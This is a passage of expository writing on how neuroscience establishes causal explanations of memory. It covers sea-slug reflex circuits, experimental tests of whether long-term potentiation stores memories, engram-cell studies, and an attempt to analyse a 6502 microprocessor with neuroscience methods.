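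How much the direct synapses matter therefore depends on what an experimenter measures. Antonov and colleagues measured the peak of the withdrawal, which an early burst should strongly affect. Many studies of long-term sensitisation instead measure how long the siphon stays withdrawn. If the model is right, the direct synapses affect this duration much less, although the LE neurons could still affect it through the interneurons they excite.

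The mechanism of habituation also depends on where the animal is touched, even when the movement and the kind of learning are the same. Habituation to touches on the siphon is specific to the spot touched, which suggests that the change is in the sensory neurons for that spot or their synapses. But *Network processes involved in the mediation of short-term habituation in Aplysia* describes evidence that the siphon's response to touches on the tail habituates through interneurons, and that this requires inhibition in the abdominal ganglion.

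*Complexities of a simple system*, a review of the gill-withdrawal reflex, says that research on the reflex has produced some of the most powerful cellular explanations of learning, but calls the reflex "anything but simple". Glanzman wrote in 2010 that the field had "only partial cellular accounts of learning", even for simple forms of learning in simple animals.

### A proposal for more complex learning

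Hawkins and Kandel suggested in 1984 that the same few parts could explain two more complex forms of learning. In second-order conditioning, an animal first learns that touch A predicts a shock. The experimenter then applies touch B before touch A, and the animal comes to respond to B as well, although no shock ever followed B. In blocking, an animal that has already learned that A predicts a shock receives A and B together before each shock, and learns little about B.

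Hawkins and Kandel's circuit has a sensory neuron for each touch and one interneuron that releases serotonin when the tail is shocked. The sensory neurons excite both this interneuron and the motor neuron, and learning strengthens both connections. After training, touch A can therefore trigger serotonin release by itself, so it can replace the shock in training touch B. To explain blocking, they proposed that the interneuron's output drops quickly once A has made it fire. When the shock arrives, the interneuron would then release too little serotonin to strengthen B's synapses.

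Buonomano and colleagues simulated this circuit in 1990. It produced second-order conditioning with one interneuron threshold and blocking with another, but no single set of values produced both. A different circuit, in which neighbouring pathways inhibit each other, could produce both effects. That circuit was also hypothetical, so the simulation revealed a problem with the first proposal but did not show what happens in the animal.

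Hawkins and Kandel called their arguments about effects that nobody had yet tested in *Aplysia* "entirely speculative". Bickle later presented these forms of learning as completely explained by combinations of the known cellular properties, given some reasonable assumptions. Experimenters later found second-order conditioning in the reflex, which confirms that the animal can learn this way but doesn't show how. Much of the work in Kandel's laboratory moved to pairs of cells in a dish, with the experimenter supplying the serotonin. This was a good way to study the molecules, but it left out the interneuron on which the 1984 proposal depends.

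### Whether the synapses store the memory

Glanzman's laboratory has since questioned whether the synapses hold the long-term memory. In 2014, Chen and colleagues in that laboratory gave cultured pairs of sensory and motor neurons repeated pulses of serotonin, and the sensory neurons grew new contacts with the motor neurons. Two treatments that disrupt memory then returned the number of contacts to its original level. But the lost contacts were an apparently random mixture of old and new ones, so the original pattern didn't come back.

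In whole animals, the same treatments seemed to erase long-term sensitisation, but a few more shocks, too few to sensitise an untrained animal, brought it back. Chen and colleagues concluded that a trace of the memory had survived the loss of the synaptic changes, perhaps in the cell nucleus.

Parker summarises this as a claim that the synaptic changes are an epiphenomenon, a by-product with no effect of its own. The experiment doesn't require such a strong conclusion. The sensitisation disappeared when the treatments reversed the synaptic growth, as expected if the memory affects behaviour through those synapses. Something in the cell body could keep the cell ready to rebuild them. The 2003 injections are also evidence against calling the changes a by-product, but they concerned conditioning over less than two hours, and a memory that lasts for days may depend on other processes.

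In 2018 Bédécarrats and colleagues, also in Glanzman's laboratory, took RNA from the nervous systems of sensitised animals and injected it into untrained ones. RNA carries copies of genetic instructions and helps control which genes are active. A day later, the seven animals that received RNA from sensitised donors withdrew their siphons for about 40 seconds on average after a touch. Animals given RNA from untrained donors withdrew theirs only briefly, so the injection itself wasn't the cause. A drug that prevents cells from attaching certain chemical marks to their DNA blocked the effect.

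This experiment tests whether RNA is sufficient to transfer sensitisation, but sensitisation only requires the animal to become more responsive. Any substance that makes its sensory neurons easier to excite might do that without carrying a record of the shocks. The RNA did make isolated sensory neurons, but not motor neurons, more excitable. A more convincing experiment would condition the donors to respond to a touch on one part of the siphon but not another. If the recipients then responded more strongly to a touch on the same part, a general rise in excitability couldn't explain it.

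More excitable sensory neurons would fire more spikes after each touch, and these spikes would also affect the reflex partly through the disputed synapses. Even if RNA stores the memory, an explanation of the behaviour still has to include the direct synapses, interneurons and motor neurons that turn those spikes into a withdrawal.

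## Whether long-term potentiation causes memory

In *Aplysia*, experimenters could inject a large share of the neurons involved in one movement and check whether the animal still learned. Nobody can do the same in a rat, whose brain has about 200 million neurons. Most researchers who study memory in mammals have instead studied one candidate mechanism, long-term potentiation (LTP), a lasting increase in synaptic strength after certain patterns of stimulation. Many believe that the brain stores memories this way. There is good evidence that changes in synaptic strength affect whether an animal can form and recall some memories, but much weaker evidence that the brain stores what it has learned in the strength of its synapses.

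### How experimenters produce and measure LTP

Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo described LTP in 1973 in anaesthetised rabbits. They worked on the hippocampus, a part of the brain that people need in order to form new memories of events. A typical experiment has four steps:

1. The experimenter places one electrode among a bundle of axons and another near the cells that those axons contact.
2. Single pulses to the axons, many seconds apart, each produce a small response. Its initial slope serves as the baseline measure of synaptic strength.
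3. The experimenter delivers a rapid burst, such as 100 pulses in one second.
4. The single pulses resume. If they now produce a larger response, and it stays larger for hours, the synapses have undergone LTP.

The best-studied form of long-term potentiation depends on two kinds of glutamate receptor in the receiving cell. AMPA receptors open as soon as glutamate binds to them, and carry most of the ordinary response. NMDA receptors also bind glutamate, but a magnesium ion blocks their channel until the cell is strongly excited. They therefore open only when the sending cell has just released glutamate and the receiving cell is active. Calcium then flows in and activates enzymes, including CaMKII, and the cell adds AMPA receptors to the synapse, which strengthens it. Slow stimulation, such as 900 pulses at one a second, lets in less calcium and weakens the synapse. This weakening is called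 long-term depression (LTD).

LTP has several properties that a memory mechanism would need. It mostly affects the synapses that were active, so a cell can strengthen one input without strengthening its neighbours. A weak input can become stronger if a strong one excites the cell at the same moment, which could link a tone to a shock. LTP can also last a long time, and in at least one experiment it lasted a year. The early part does not require new proteins, but drugs that block protein synthesis make LTP fade after a few hours.

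These properties make LTP a plausible mechanism for memory, but they don't show that it causes memory. The standard experiment makes thousands of axons fire together 100 times a second, which no animal's brain does on its own. Like the experiment on *Aplysia* cells in a dish, it shows only what synapses can do.

### Four tests

Martin, Grimwood and Morris (2000), in *Synaptic plasticity and memory*, stated the hypothesis in a form that experiments could contradict. When a memory forms, activity changes the strength of the appropriate synapses, and this change is "both necessary and sufficient for the information storage" behind the kind of memory that the brain area supports. They proposed four tests:

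1. **Detection.** After an animal learns, some synapses in the relevant area should have changed.
2. **Prevention.** If an experimenter blocks the change during learning, the animal should not remember.
3. **Reversal.** If an experimenter undoes the change after learning, the animal should forget.
4. **Mimicry.** If an experimenter produces the same changes artificially, the animal should remember something that never happened.

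The list resembles the conditions Silva and Bickle later set for molecular explanations, which include that increasing a process should bring on the behaviour. Mimicry is harder to satisfy than that condition, because the experimenter would have to know which synapses to change.

### Detecting LTP after learning

Changes from a single memory are hard to find because they are probably sparse. If learning doubles the strength of 2% of the synapses near an electrode, the average strength rises by only 2%, which ordinary recording noise can hide.

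In 2006 Jonathan Whitlock, Mark Bear and colleagues trained rats on a task they learn in one trial. A rat walks into a dark chamber, gets a shock and stays out afterwards. The researchers had placed several electrodes in the hippocampus, and after training the synaptic response grew at some of them but not at others. They then tried to induce LTP with rapid bursts of stimulation, and got less of it where training had already increased the response. This effect, called occlusion, suggests that learning had used up part of the synapses' capacity for LTP. According to Oxford University Press' *Experimental Panel 16.2*, the changes after learning matched those of ordinary LTP in kind and size.

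Occlusion is good evidence that learning and electrical stimulation change synapses in the same way. The experiment manipulated the training and measured the synapses, so it shows that learning produces LTP, but LTP is still only correlated with the rat's later caution.

Later experiments found the changes at synapses between cells that were active during learning. In *Encoding of contextual fear memory in hippocampal–amygdala circuit* (2020), experimenters labelled hippocampal neurons that were active in a particular room and amygdala neurons that were active when the mouse was afraid. After the mouse learned to fear the room, the synapses between these two groups were stronger, but a random sample of hippocampal inputs to the same fear neurons showed no difference. A 2021 review, *A Synaptic Framework for the Persistence of Memory Engrams*, describes a similar result within the hippocampus,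 where synapses between cells that had both been active during learning became larger and denser. Stress alone would be unlikely to change synapses so selectively. The evidence is still correlational, but it shows which synapses to manipulate to test whether the changes cause memory.

### Blocking NMDA receptors during learning

Morris, Anderson and colleagues ran the best-known prevention test (*Selective impairment of learning and blockade of long-term potentiation*, 1986). In Richard Morris's water maze, a rat swims in a pool of cloudy water until it finds a platform just below the surface. Over several trials, normal rats learn to swim straight to the platform, using landmarks around the room. The researchers continuously infused the brains of some rats with AP5, a drug that blocks NMDA receptors.

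The rats given AP5 learned the platform's location poorly. They could still learn to tell two visual patterns apart, a task that doesn't need the hippocampus, so the drug had not just made them blind, weak or unwilling. AP5 also suppressed LTP in living rats. A mirror-image form of the molecule, which barely acts on NMDA receptors, did not affect behaviour. Morris (1989), in *Synaptic plasticity and learning*, reported five further experiments in which AP5 again impaired spatial learning but not visual discrimination.

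The controls were careful for their time, but critics found several other explanations. AP5 spread beyond the hippocampus into the forebrain. Blocking NMDA receptors can disturb movement and the senses. AP5 also reduces anxiety, as do Valium and related drugs, which have similar effects on learning. In some experiments, animals with blocked receptors learned slowly instead of failing to learn.

A 1995 result is harder to fit with the hypothesis. David Bannerman and colleagues trained rats in one water maze, then gave them AP5 and trained them in a second maze in a different room. The rats learned the new location almost normally. If the brain needed NMDA receptors to store a location, practice somewhere else shouldn't have helped. Part of the original impairment must therefore have been in something else, such as learning what the task required.

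The AP5 experiments show that NMDA receptors are causally relevant to learning a first water maze. They don't show that LTP is, because the drug changed both LTP and learning. Both could depend on the receptor without either depending on the other, just as x and y both depended on the hidden cell z.

### Removing a gene

In 1992 two groups avoided the problems of drugs by breeding mice that lacked an enzyme involved in LTP. Alcino Silva and colleagues removed the main form of CaMKII in the forebrain, and Seth Grant and colleagues removed the enzyme fyn.

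| | Without CaMKII | Without fyn |
|---|---|---|
| LTP | Usually absent, but sometimes normal | Reduced, but stronger stimulation could produce it |
| Spatial learning | Impaired | Impaired |
| Response to two pulses in quick succession | Second response grew less than normal | Same tendency, not statistically significant |
| Anatomy of the hippocampus | No obvious defects | Too many cells in two regions, disordered dendrites in a third |
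| Temperament | Jumpy, and frantic to avoid human touch | Not a focus of the study |

The mice's temperament matters because an experimenter has to pick up a mouse to put it in the pool, and a mouse that panics when touched may learn little on that trial. The response to paired pulses matters too. Normally the second of two pulses in quick succession produces a larger response than the first. Without this short-term boost, a rapid burst excites the receiving cell less and may be too weak to cause LTP. The mice would then have a general fault in their synapses, which could impair learning by itself.

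Grant and colleagues thought their result was consistent with LTP being causally important. It is, but a misbuilt hippocampus would be just as likely as impaired LTP to disrupt spatial learning. Each knock-out shows that a gene is causally relevant to spatial learning. The link between LTP and learning is again a correlation, in mice that had developed abnormally from conception.

Tsien, Huerta and Tonegawa (1996), in *The Essential Role of Hippocampal CA1 NMDA Receptor–Dependent Synaptic Plasticity*, answered much of this criticism. They bred mice that lacked the NMDA receptor only in the main cells of one hippocampal region, CA1. The mice grew up without obvious abnormalities, but their CA1 synapses no longer underwent LTP. They had poor spatial memory but learned a non-spatial task normally.

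Even so, in 2012 Bannerman and colleagues found that mice lacking NMDA receptors in CA1 and the neighbouring dentate gyrus learned the standard water maze. The mice had trouble only when the pool contained two identical markers and just one showed where the platform was. They seemed able to store the location but unable to use it to overrule a misleading cue. On this account, NMDA receptors in the hippocampus have a different causal role from the one proposed in the hypothesis.

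### Erasing a memory with an enzyme blocker

Reversal tests avoid several of these objections because a treatment given after training can't interfere with learning. The most famous one involved PKMζ, an enzyme that stays active long after the cell makes it, which would make it a good candidate for keeping a synapse strong.

In 2006 Todd Sacktor, André Fenton and colleagues trained rats to avoid one sector of a slowly turning platform. A day later they injected ZIP, a peptide designed to block PKMζ, into the hippocampus. The rats no longer avoided the sector, apparently because ZIP had erased the memory. ZIP also reversed LTP that the researchers had induced a day earlier.

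In 2013 two other groups bred mice without PKMζ. The mice had normal LTP and memory, and ZIP still disrupted both, so ZIP must act on something besides PKMζ. Others later found that ZIP suppresses activity in the hippocampus generally.

Sacktor's group replied in 2016 that a related enzyme takes over in mice born without PKMζ. Because of this degeneracy, the failed necessity test in those knock-out mice doesn't rule out a role for PKMζ in normal mice. When the group stopped normal mice from making PKMζ, both lasting LTP and long-term spatial memory were impaired. The same treatment had no effect on the knock-out mice, which make no PKMζ. These results show that PKMζ is causally relevant to both LTP and memory in normal mice. But the ZIP experiment, which first persuaded many people, can no longer count as a clean reversal of LTP.

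In 2002 one group slowed the decay of LTP in rats by giving them an NMDA blocker after inducing it. Rats given the drug after training also remembered a location for longer. This is what one would expect if forgetting involved the loss of LTP, even though the same type of drug impairs learning when given before training. But the drug reached the whole brain, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the memory depended on the synapses where LTP was preserved.

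### Switching a fear off and on

Nabavi, Fox and colleagues solved this problem by choosing the synapses in advance (*Engineering a memory with LTD and LTP*, 2014). In ordinary fear conditioning, a rat hears a tone just before a shock and later fears the tone. Instead of playing a tone, Nabavi and colleagues made neurons in the rat's auditory areas sensitive to light and shone light on the ends of their axons in the lateral amygdala, which is essential for this kind of learning. The rat's cue was therefore activity in a known set of axons, and the same light could later strengthen or weaken those axons' synapses.

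The researchers measured fear by how much less a rat pressed a lever for a reward. The light interrupted the pressing only after they had paired it with shocks.

The experimenters first looked for LTP in slices of the amygdala. To compare synapses across cells, they divided the AMPA part of each response by the NMDA part, a ratio that rises with LTP. It averaged 4.4 in rats that had received light and shock together, 2.1 in rats that had received them at separate times, and 2.4 in untrained rats. The higher ratio in the first group is the sign of LTP that the detection test requires.

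Then they gave the rats slow pulses of light to induce LTD, or rapid ones to induce LTP, and tested them with the original cue a day after each treatment.

| Rats | Treatments in order, and whether the rats then feared the light |
|---|---|
| 12 | Pairing: yes. LTD: no. LTP: yes. LTD: no. LTP: yes. |
| 4 | LTD: no. LTP: no. Pairing: yes. LTD: no. LTP: yes. |
| 5 | LTP: no. Pairing: yes. LTD: no. LTP: yes. |

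In the first group, weakening the synapses removed the fear and strengthening them restored it, and both effects occurred twice. Other experimenters got the same result in mice (*Synaptic plasticity-dependent competition rule influences memory formation*, 2021). In these mice, LTD reduced fear of a tone for up to 14 days but didn't affect fear of the place where they had been shocked, so it hadn't made them generally fearless.

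This is the strongest evidence that synaptic strength is causally relevant to a memory. The 2024 review *Neural ensembles* calls it the "ultimate proof" of a causal relationship between plasticity and memory.

The results from the other two groups show why this isn't proof of storage. LTP produced no fear in untrained rats, so the experiment fails the mimicry test. Nabavi and colleagues conclude that LTP at these inputs may be necessary but not sufficient. They suggest that LTP may have to occur at a particular subset of synapses, perhaps those onto neurons that the shock also excites, or that pairing causes further changes.

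The restored fear is also puzzling if synaptic strength is the whole memory. The rapid light pulses were the same for every rat and carried no information about shocks, yet they produced fear only in rats that had once learned to fear the light. The trained rats must therefore still have differed from the others after LTD had removed their fear. The difference could have been a pattern of stronger and weaker synapses that LTD had not fully erased, or a change somewhere else.

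The size of the changes is consistent with either possibility. In ten anaesthetised rats, the slow pulses reduced the average response in the amygdala to 82% of its baseline, and the rapid ones raised it to 118%. Averages like these can include much larger changes at the few synapses that matter, but they make it unlikely that LTD completely reset every synapse.

Finally, Nabavi and colleagues tried to reverse extinction, in which a rat stops fearing a cue after encountering it many times without a shock. Inducing LTP did not bring the fear back. Extinction therefore isn't just LTD, and strong synapses in the cue's pathway don't guarantee that the animal will be afraid.

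### Recalling a memory whose synapses never stayed strong

The German zoologist Richard Semon coined the word "engram" for the lasting physical change that an experience leaves in the brain. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* (2017) recounts how the psychologist Karl Lashley later looked for engrams by cutting out pieces of rats' brains. He failed to find one in any single place, and joked that learning was just not possible.

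Experimenters now look for engram cells, neurons that were active during learning and whose reactivation brings the memory back. They use the gene *c-fos*, which switches on in very active neurons. In specially bred mice, this gene makes the active cells produce a light-sensitive protein, but only while a certain drug is absent from the food. The experimenter can therefore label the cells active during one lesson and later control them with light. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* (2026) lists many such experiments on the dentate gyrus. Silencing the labelled cells weakens a fear memory, and stimulating them can trigger it. These results establish that the cells are causally relevant, but not which of their properties stores the memory.

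In 2015 Tomás Ryan, Susumu Tonegawa and others at MIT combined this method with a drug that prevents lasting LTP. They labelled cells in the dentate gyrus while mice received shocks in a box, called box B. Immediately afterwards they injected some mice with the drug, anisomycin, which blocks protein synthesis, and the rest with salt water.

The next day, the labelled cells of the salt-water mice had stronger synapses than their unlabelled neighbours, and more dendritic spines, the small bumps on which most excitatory synapses sit. In the mice given anisomycin, labelled and unlabelled cells did not differ in either respect, and the mice froze much less when they returned to box B. Up to this point the experiment was an ordinary prevention test, and its results fit the claim that LTP causes memory.

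Then the researchers put the mice in a different box, A, and switched on the light. Both groups froze equally. When the amnesic mice went back to box B the next day, they again showed little fear. The memory had survived, but being in box B couldn't make the mice recall it.

The researchers ruled out several simple explanations. Light had no such effect on mice that had never been shocked in box B, so stimulating these cells isn't frightening in itself. It also had no effect on mice whose CA1 region had been silenced during training, which suggests that light can't bring back a memory the animal never formed. A second drug that blocks protein synthesis gave the same result as anisomycin, and activating labelled cells in CA1 or the amygdala also brought back the memory. Others have since used light to recover memories lost without any drug. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram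 expression across development* (2023), mice learned a fear at 17 days old and forgot it, as young mice normally do, but froze at 63 days when light activated the cells labelled during learning.

Because the experimenters had labelled the cells in the dentate gyrus that stood for box B, the light could activate those cells specifically. But it didn't supply their association with danger. The mouse's brain must have stored that association somewhere, although the synapses onto the labelled cells were no stronger than those onto their neighbours.

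Ryan and colleagues suggested that the brain stores the memory in the pattern of connections between engram cells, and that strong synapses let natural cues activate those cells. Their evidence for storage in connections is correlational. In brain slices, labelled cells in the dentate gyrus were more likely to connect to labelled cells in the next region, CA3, than to unlabelled ones, and anisomycin didn't change this.

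In 2017 Roy, Muralidhar and colleagues, from the same laboratory, went further and blocked the connections from the engram cells to downstream regions. This prevented recall by light, so those connections are causally relevant. They also made the amnesic cells grow more spines, after which natural cues could bring back the memory. With weaker light, the amnesic mice recalled the fear only partly. These results give synaptic strength a more definite causal role than any earlier experiment had, in controlling how easily a cue can reach the memory. *Natural forgetting reversibly modulates engram expression* (2024) is consistent with this, since engram cells had fewer and smaller spines two weeks after training, when the mice had forgotten.

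### How much the amnesia experiments rule out

Defenders of LTP have good replies. Protein-synthesis blockers leave the first hours of LTP intact, so a brief strengthening during training could have built the new connections and then faded. Ryan and colleagues accept that rapid strengthening is probably crucial during learning. A connection between two engram cells is also a synapse, and *What is memory?* (2016) describes how brief strengthening might leave a lasting one. Before learning, some synapses are silent, with NMDA receptors but no working AMPA receptors. Learning could switch them on, and they could stay on at ordinary strength after the extra strengthening had gone.

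The same idea would explain the restored fear in Nabavi and colleagues' rats. If pairing had connected the axons that the light stimulated to the right neurons, LTD could have made those connections too weak to cause fear without removing them. Strengthening all of the axons' synapses would then restore the fear, but only in rats that had those connections.

The measurements in amnesic mice were also incomplete. The researchers compared synaptic strength mainly at the inputs to the dentate gyrus. At the connection to CA3, they counted how often cells were linked, which might not reveal a difference in strength. The mice hadn't lost their memory completely either. When they returned to box B, more of the labelled cells in CA3 and the amygdala became active again than expected by chance.

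There is also evidence against the connection theory. In 2025 Uytiepo and colleagues labelled cells that had been active while mice learned, and reconstructed their synapses with an electron microscope. In the pathway from CA3 to CA1, these cells were not much more likely to connect with each other than with other cells. Instead, many of their axon endings had come to contact several cells at once. Ryan's group tested a different pathway, so both findings may be right. But engram cells evidently don't connect preferentially with each other in every pathway.

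### Two verdicts on the same evidence

Martin and Morris (2002), in *New life in an old idea*, wrote that most researchers accepted the link between synaptic change and memory, although definitive proof was missing. In 2018, Bliss and colleagues acknowledged that such proof was still missing for LTP, but Parker quotes them as adding that "few neuroscientists doubt that such proof will eventually be forthcoming." The fear experiments of 2014 were already available to them, so they evidently didn't regard those as definitive.

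The sceptics had reached their conclusion a year earlier, in 2017, when Queenan and colleagues, including Ryan, wrote that "gross synaptic strengthening can be excluded" as the way the brain stores memories. The amnesia experiments are strong evidence that a memory can outlast a general increase in the strength of its cells' inputs. The word "gross" matters because the experiments don't exclude storage in a finer pattern of synapses, some of them possibly no stronger than average.

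Bliss and colleagues may turn out to be right, but they are making a prediction. Much of the evidence they could cite shows only that LTP accompanies learning, or that a drug or gene affects both LTP and learning. The 2014 experiment is better evidence. The two camps disagree less about the role of LTP than they seem to. Both accept that synapses strengthen during learning and that this affects recall, but they disagree about what remains when the animal is neither learning nor remembering.

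Mace, O'Sullivan and Wilson (2026) conclude in *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience* that the strongest claim, that synaptic strengths are the primary and exclusive store of memory, "remains unproven." They compare it with two other families of theory. In one, molecules inside the neuron store the memory, as the transfer of RNA between sea slugs might suggest. In the other, a whole ensemble of cells stores it, perhaps in the way they are connected.

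Some striking observations support the idea that molecules store memories. Some insects remember after metamorphosis has rebuilt much of their nervous system, and there are reports of flatworms that remember after growing a new head. Even cells that aren't neurons can respond for longer to spaced signals than to the same signals bunched together, much as students remember for longer when they spread out their revision. But Mace and colleagues note that nobody has shown how a neuron would read such a molecular record, and that there is little evidence for molecular storage in complex mammalian memory. More recently, *An extracellular substrate for the temporary storage of memories* (Guajardo, Starnes and colleagues, 2026) places a short-term store outside the cells.

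Because there are so many candidates, Mace and colleagues propose defining an engram by what it does, as any recurring causal pattern that links a learning event to later behaviour, whatever it is made of. Under this definition, a memory could depend on enzymes in the first minutes, synapses in the first days and something else after a year. The definition would also stop laboratories from arguing over *the* engram when they have measured different stages of it. But it doesn't specify what to look for in a particular mouse, and someone who wants to treat amnesia needs to know whether the memory is gone or just can't be retrieved.

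Mimicry is still the test that would do most to settle the matter, and the 2020 study of hippocampus and amygdala suggests a way to run it. In a mouse that has never been shocked, an experimenter could label the neurons that represent a harmless room and those that produce fear, then strengthen only the synapses between them. If the mouse froze in that room but not in a similar one, synaptic strengthening would have been enough to create a specific memory. If it didn't, even though recordings confirmed that the right synapses had strengthened, then learning must involve more than strengthening those synapses.

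## Trying neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Researchers still disagree about how the brain stores a memory, partly because they have no known answer to check their explanations against. They can check whether an experiment was done well, but it is harder to tell whether their methods lead to true explanations. One way to test the methods is to apply them to a machine that people already understand. If they suggest a false explanation of the machine, they could also suggest a false explanation of a brain, where nobody would notice the error.

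In 1962 the psychologist Richard Gregory gave the example of a car engine that vibrates, splutters and loses power when someone removes a spark plug. A person who didn't know what spark plugs do might conclude that they suppress vibration. In *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, an interview recorded in 2006, Gregory made the same point about a radio that howls when someone takes a part out. The radio howls because it is now a different system whose remaining parts work differently, not because the missing part was there to prevent howling.

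Lazebnik (2002), in *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, imagined biologists who shoot metal particles at many identical radios and record which damaged parts go with which faults. They would produce a long catalogue, but Lazebnik's test of understanding was whether they could repair a broken radio. A radio is much simpler than a nervous system, so Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording looked for a more complex machine.

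### A chip and three games

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the 3,510 switching transistors of the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Each transistor has three terminals, and a high voltage on one lets current flow between the other two.

A group called Visual6502 had already dissolved the chip's casing in hot acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced every transistor and wire. Programmers used this connectome to build a simulator that calculates the state of each transistor and the voltage on each wire. The simulator is accurate enough to run the original games.

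Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated them as three behaviours of one animal. Nobody played the games, because the simulator was too slow and had no working joystick, so the chip was mostly starting them up. The researchers could record everything without noise and change any transistor.

### What a correct explanation contains

Computer science students learn to understand a processor as a set of nested mechanisms. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into signals that switch other parts on or off. If the instruction is to add two numbers, these signals send the numbers from registers, which each store eight binary digits (bits), to the arithmetic unit. The result goes back to a register or to memory, and the chip fetches the next instruction.

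The arithmetic unit contains an adder, which is a row of one-bit adders. Each of these takes one bit from each number, A and B, and a carry C from the place to its right. It produces a sum bit S and a new carry C′:

S = A XOR B XOR C

C′ = (A AND B) OR (C AND (A XOR B))

AND gives 1 if both inputs are 1, OR if at least one is, and XOR if exactly one is. So S is 1 when an odd number of the three inputs are 1, and C′ is 1 when at least two are. Engineers implement AND, OR and XOR as logic gates, each built from a few transistors.

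This account covers all three of Marr's levels and lets someone predict what will happen if a part fails. Jonas and Kording asked how much of the account the usual neuroscience methods would recover.

### The wiring diagram

The connectome was very useful for simulating the chip. A transistor follows a simple, known rule, so that rule and the wiring were enough to reproduce the chip's behaviour. The simulated worm failed at this partly because nobody has comparable rules for its neurons. But someone can use the simulator to reproduce every frame of Donkey Kong without understanding how the chip works, or even knowing what an adder is.

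Jonas and Kording looked for an explanation in the wiring with an algorithm that sorts cells into types by their connections. They applied it to the area around three of the registers. One type contained transistors that store a value, two contained mostly inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 or the reverse, and another controlled the registers' access to a shared set of wires.

The groups roughly match jobs that the transistors do, so a researcher could have gone on to test whether a particular group stores information. This makes the result more useful than Jonas and Kording allow. They were unimpressed because the chip has only one physical type of transistor and the groups fell far short of explaining how the chip works. It would be a mistake to treat the groups as different kinds of component, as an anatomist might with groups of neurons.

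### The Donkey Kong transistor

For the lesion experiment, Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game.

| Games that failed | Transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,565 | 44.6% |
| One | 186 | 5.3% |
| Two | 200 | 5.7% |
| All three | 1,560 | 44.4% |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

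The 186 transistors in the second row look the most interesting. If removing a transistor stops Donkey Kong but not the other games, it passes a necessity test for that game alone. A careless researcher might then call it a Donkey Kong transistor, even though no transistor in the chip is specialised for a game.

Both statements can be true. Suppose, for example, that damage to one transistor makes the adder lose the carry from the lowest bit.

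| Addition | In binary | Correct answer | Answer with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 2 | 101 + 010 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 + 2 | 110 + 010 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 + 3 | 101 + 011 | 8 | 6 |

The lowest place produces a carry only when both numbers are odd, so the damaged chip's answer is 2 too small for two odd numbers and correct for any other pair. Suppose also that Donkey Kong must add two odd numbers to find its next instruction, and that the other games do no such addition before their first frame. Then only Donkey Kong will fail. The lesion result is correct and repeatable, but the transistor's causal role is to carry a 1 from the lowest place to the next. If the experimenters had waited for the hundredth frame, all three games might have failed.

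The other rows are also easy to misread. Jonas and Kording describe removing transistors, but they actually forced each one permanently on. This would have no visible effect on a transistor that is normally on during start-up, so the 1,565 with no effect aren't necessarily dispensable. Forcing each transistor off could have produced different counts.

A later experiment on the same chip confirms that the effect of a disturbance depends on what the chip is doing at the time. Wang and Kording (2022), in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, disturbed transistors one at a time and recorded which others changed almost immediately. Transistor 452, which can influence the chip's clock, affected many others at one point in a game and hardly any at another. Transistor 134 affected no other transistor when they tested it, even though it is wired to some.

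### Patterns in the activity

Neuroscientists often plot how a neuron's firing rate varies with a stimulus or a movement, which gives a tuning curve. Jonas and Kording counted a spike each time a transistor switched from off to on, and compared each transistor's spike rate with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. The researchers knew that the five they showed were not directly involved in setting brightness, and thought the tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game. A stage that changes both the picture and the chip's workload would act like the hidden cell z that drives both x and y.

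They then looked for correlations among 64 transistors. Most pairs were correlated weakly or not at all, but a model that treated the transistors as independent was badly wrong about how often many of them switched together. Recordings from neurons show the same combination of weak pairwise correlations and strong group patterns, and some researchers hope to use it to learn how neurons interact. The chip produces this combination with very simple interactions, so the pattern alone is weak evidence about what kind of system produced it.

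Averaging activity over whole regions of the chip, as an electrode or a brain scanner does in the brain, revealed rhythms that differed between regions. The spread of frequencies resembled that of a real brain. The clock and other repeated operations make the chip's activity periodic, but the particular frequencies in each region are by-products and reveal little about how information flows.

Jonas and Kording also applied Granger causality to these regional averages, and only some of the results were right. They correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator (the register that holds results) and that the decoder influences the status bits, which record facts such as whether the last result was zero. But during Donkey Kong they also found an influence between two parts of the decoder that work independently, and during Pitfall they missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.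 Someone without the chip's design could not have told which results were right.

Finally, they used dimensionality reduction, which summarises the activity of many units with a few patterns. They arranged the activity of all the transistors over time in a table X and searched for two smaller tables, with no negative numbers, whose product comes close to it:

X ≈ WH

One table holds the time courses of six patterns, and the other shows how much each transistor contributes to each pattern. Two of the patterns followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and another followed the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it.

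These are real and important features of the chip, so this analysis did better than the tuning curves. But the researchers chose six patterns because that number gave the most interpretable result, and they recognised the clock by comparing the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew. Even with that help, they learned that the chip reads and writes data but did not learn what it does with the data it reads.

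### Experiments that could find the adder

Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would be much more informative if the experimenter could control the exact code the chip was running. An experimenter who made the chip with the invented fault do only addition would soon notice that it went wrong only when both numbers were odd, and always by 2, which would suggest a lost carry.

NeuWrite West's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* describes how someone could build up the whole explanation by stimulating parts of the chip, which Jonas and Kording did not do:

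1. Vary the voltages on a single transistor and measure its output. This shows that it is a switch.
2. Do the same with a few connected transistors, and work out which logic gate they form.
3. Set the inputs of a slightly larger circuit and read its outputs. A one-bit adder has three inputs, so eight trials reveal everything it does.
4. Repeat this for the other modules, then use the wiring diagram to see how they fit together.

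The number of inputs to test grows quickly. An adder for two eight-bit numbers and a carry has 17 input bits, which gives 131,072 combinations. A researcher who suspects that the circuit adds can instead test a few hundred revealing cases, such as those in which a carry must travel through all eight places. The procedure also assumes that the researcher can find where one module ends and the next begins, and NeuWrite West points out that nobody knows whether the brain has a comparable hierarchy of modules.

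### Whether the chip is a fair test

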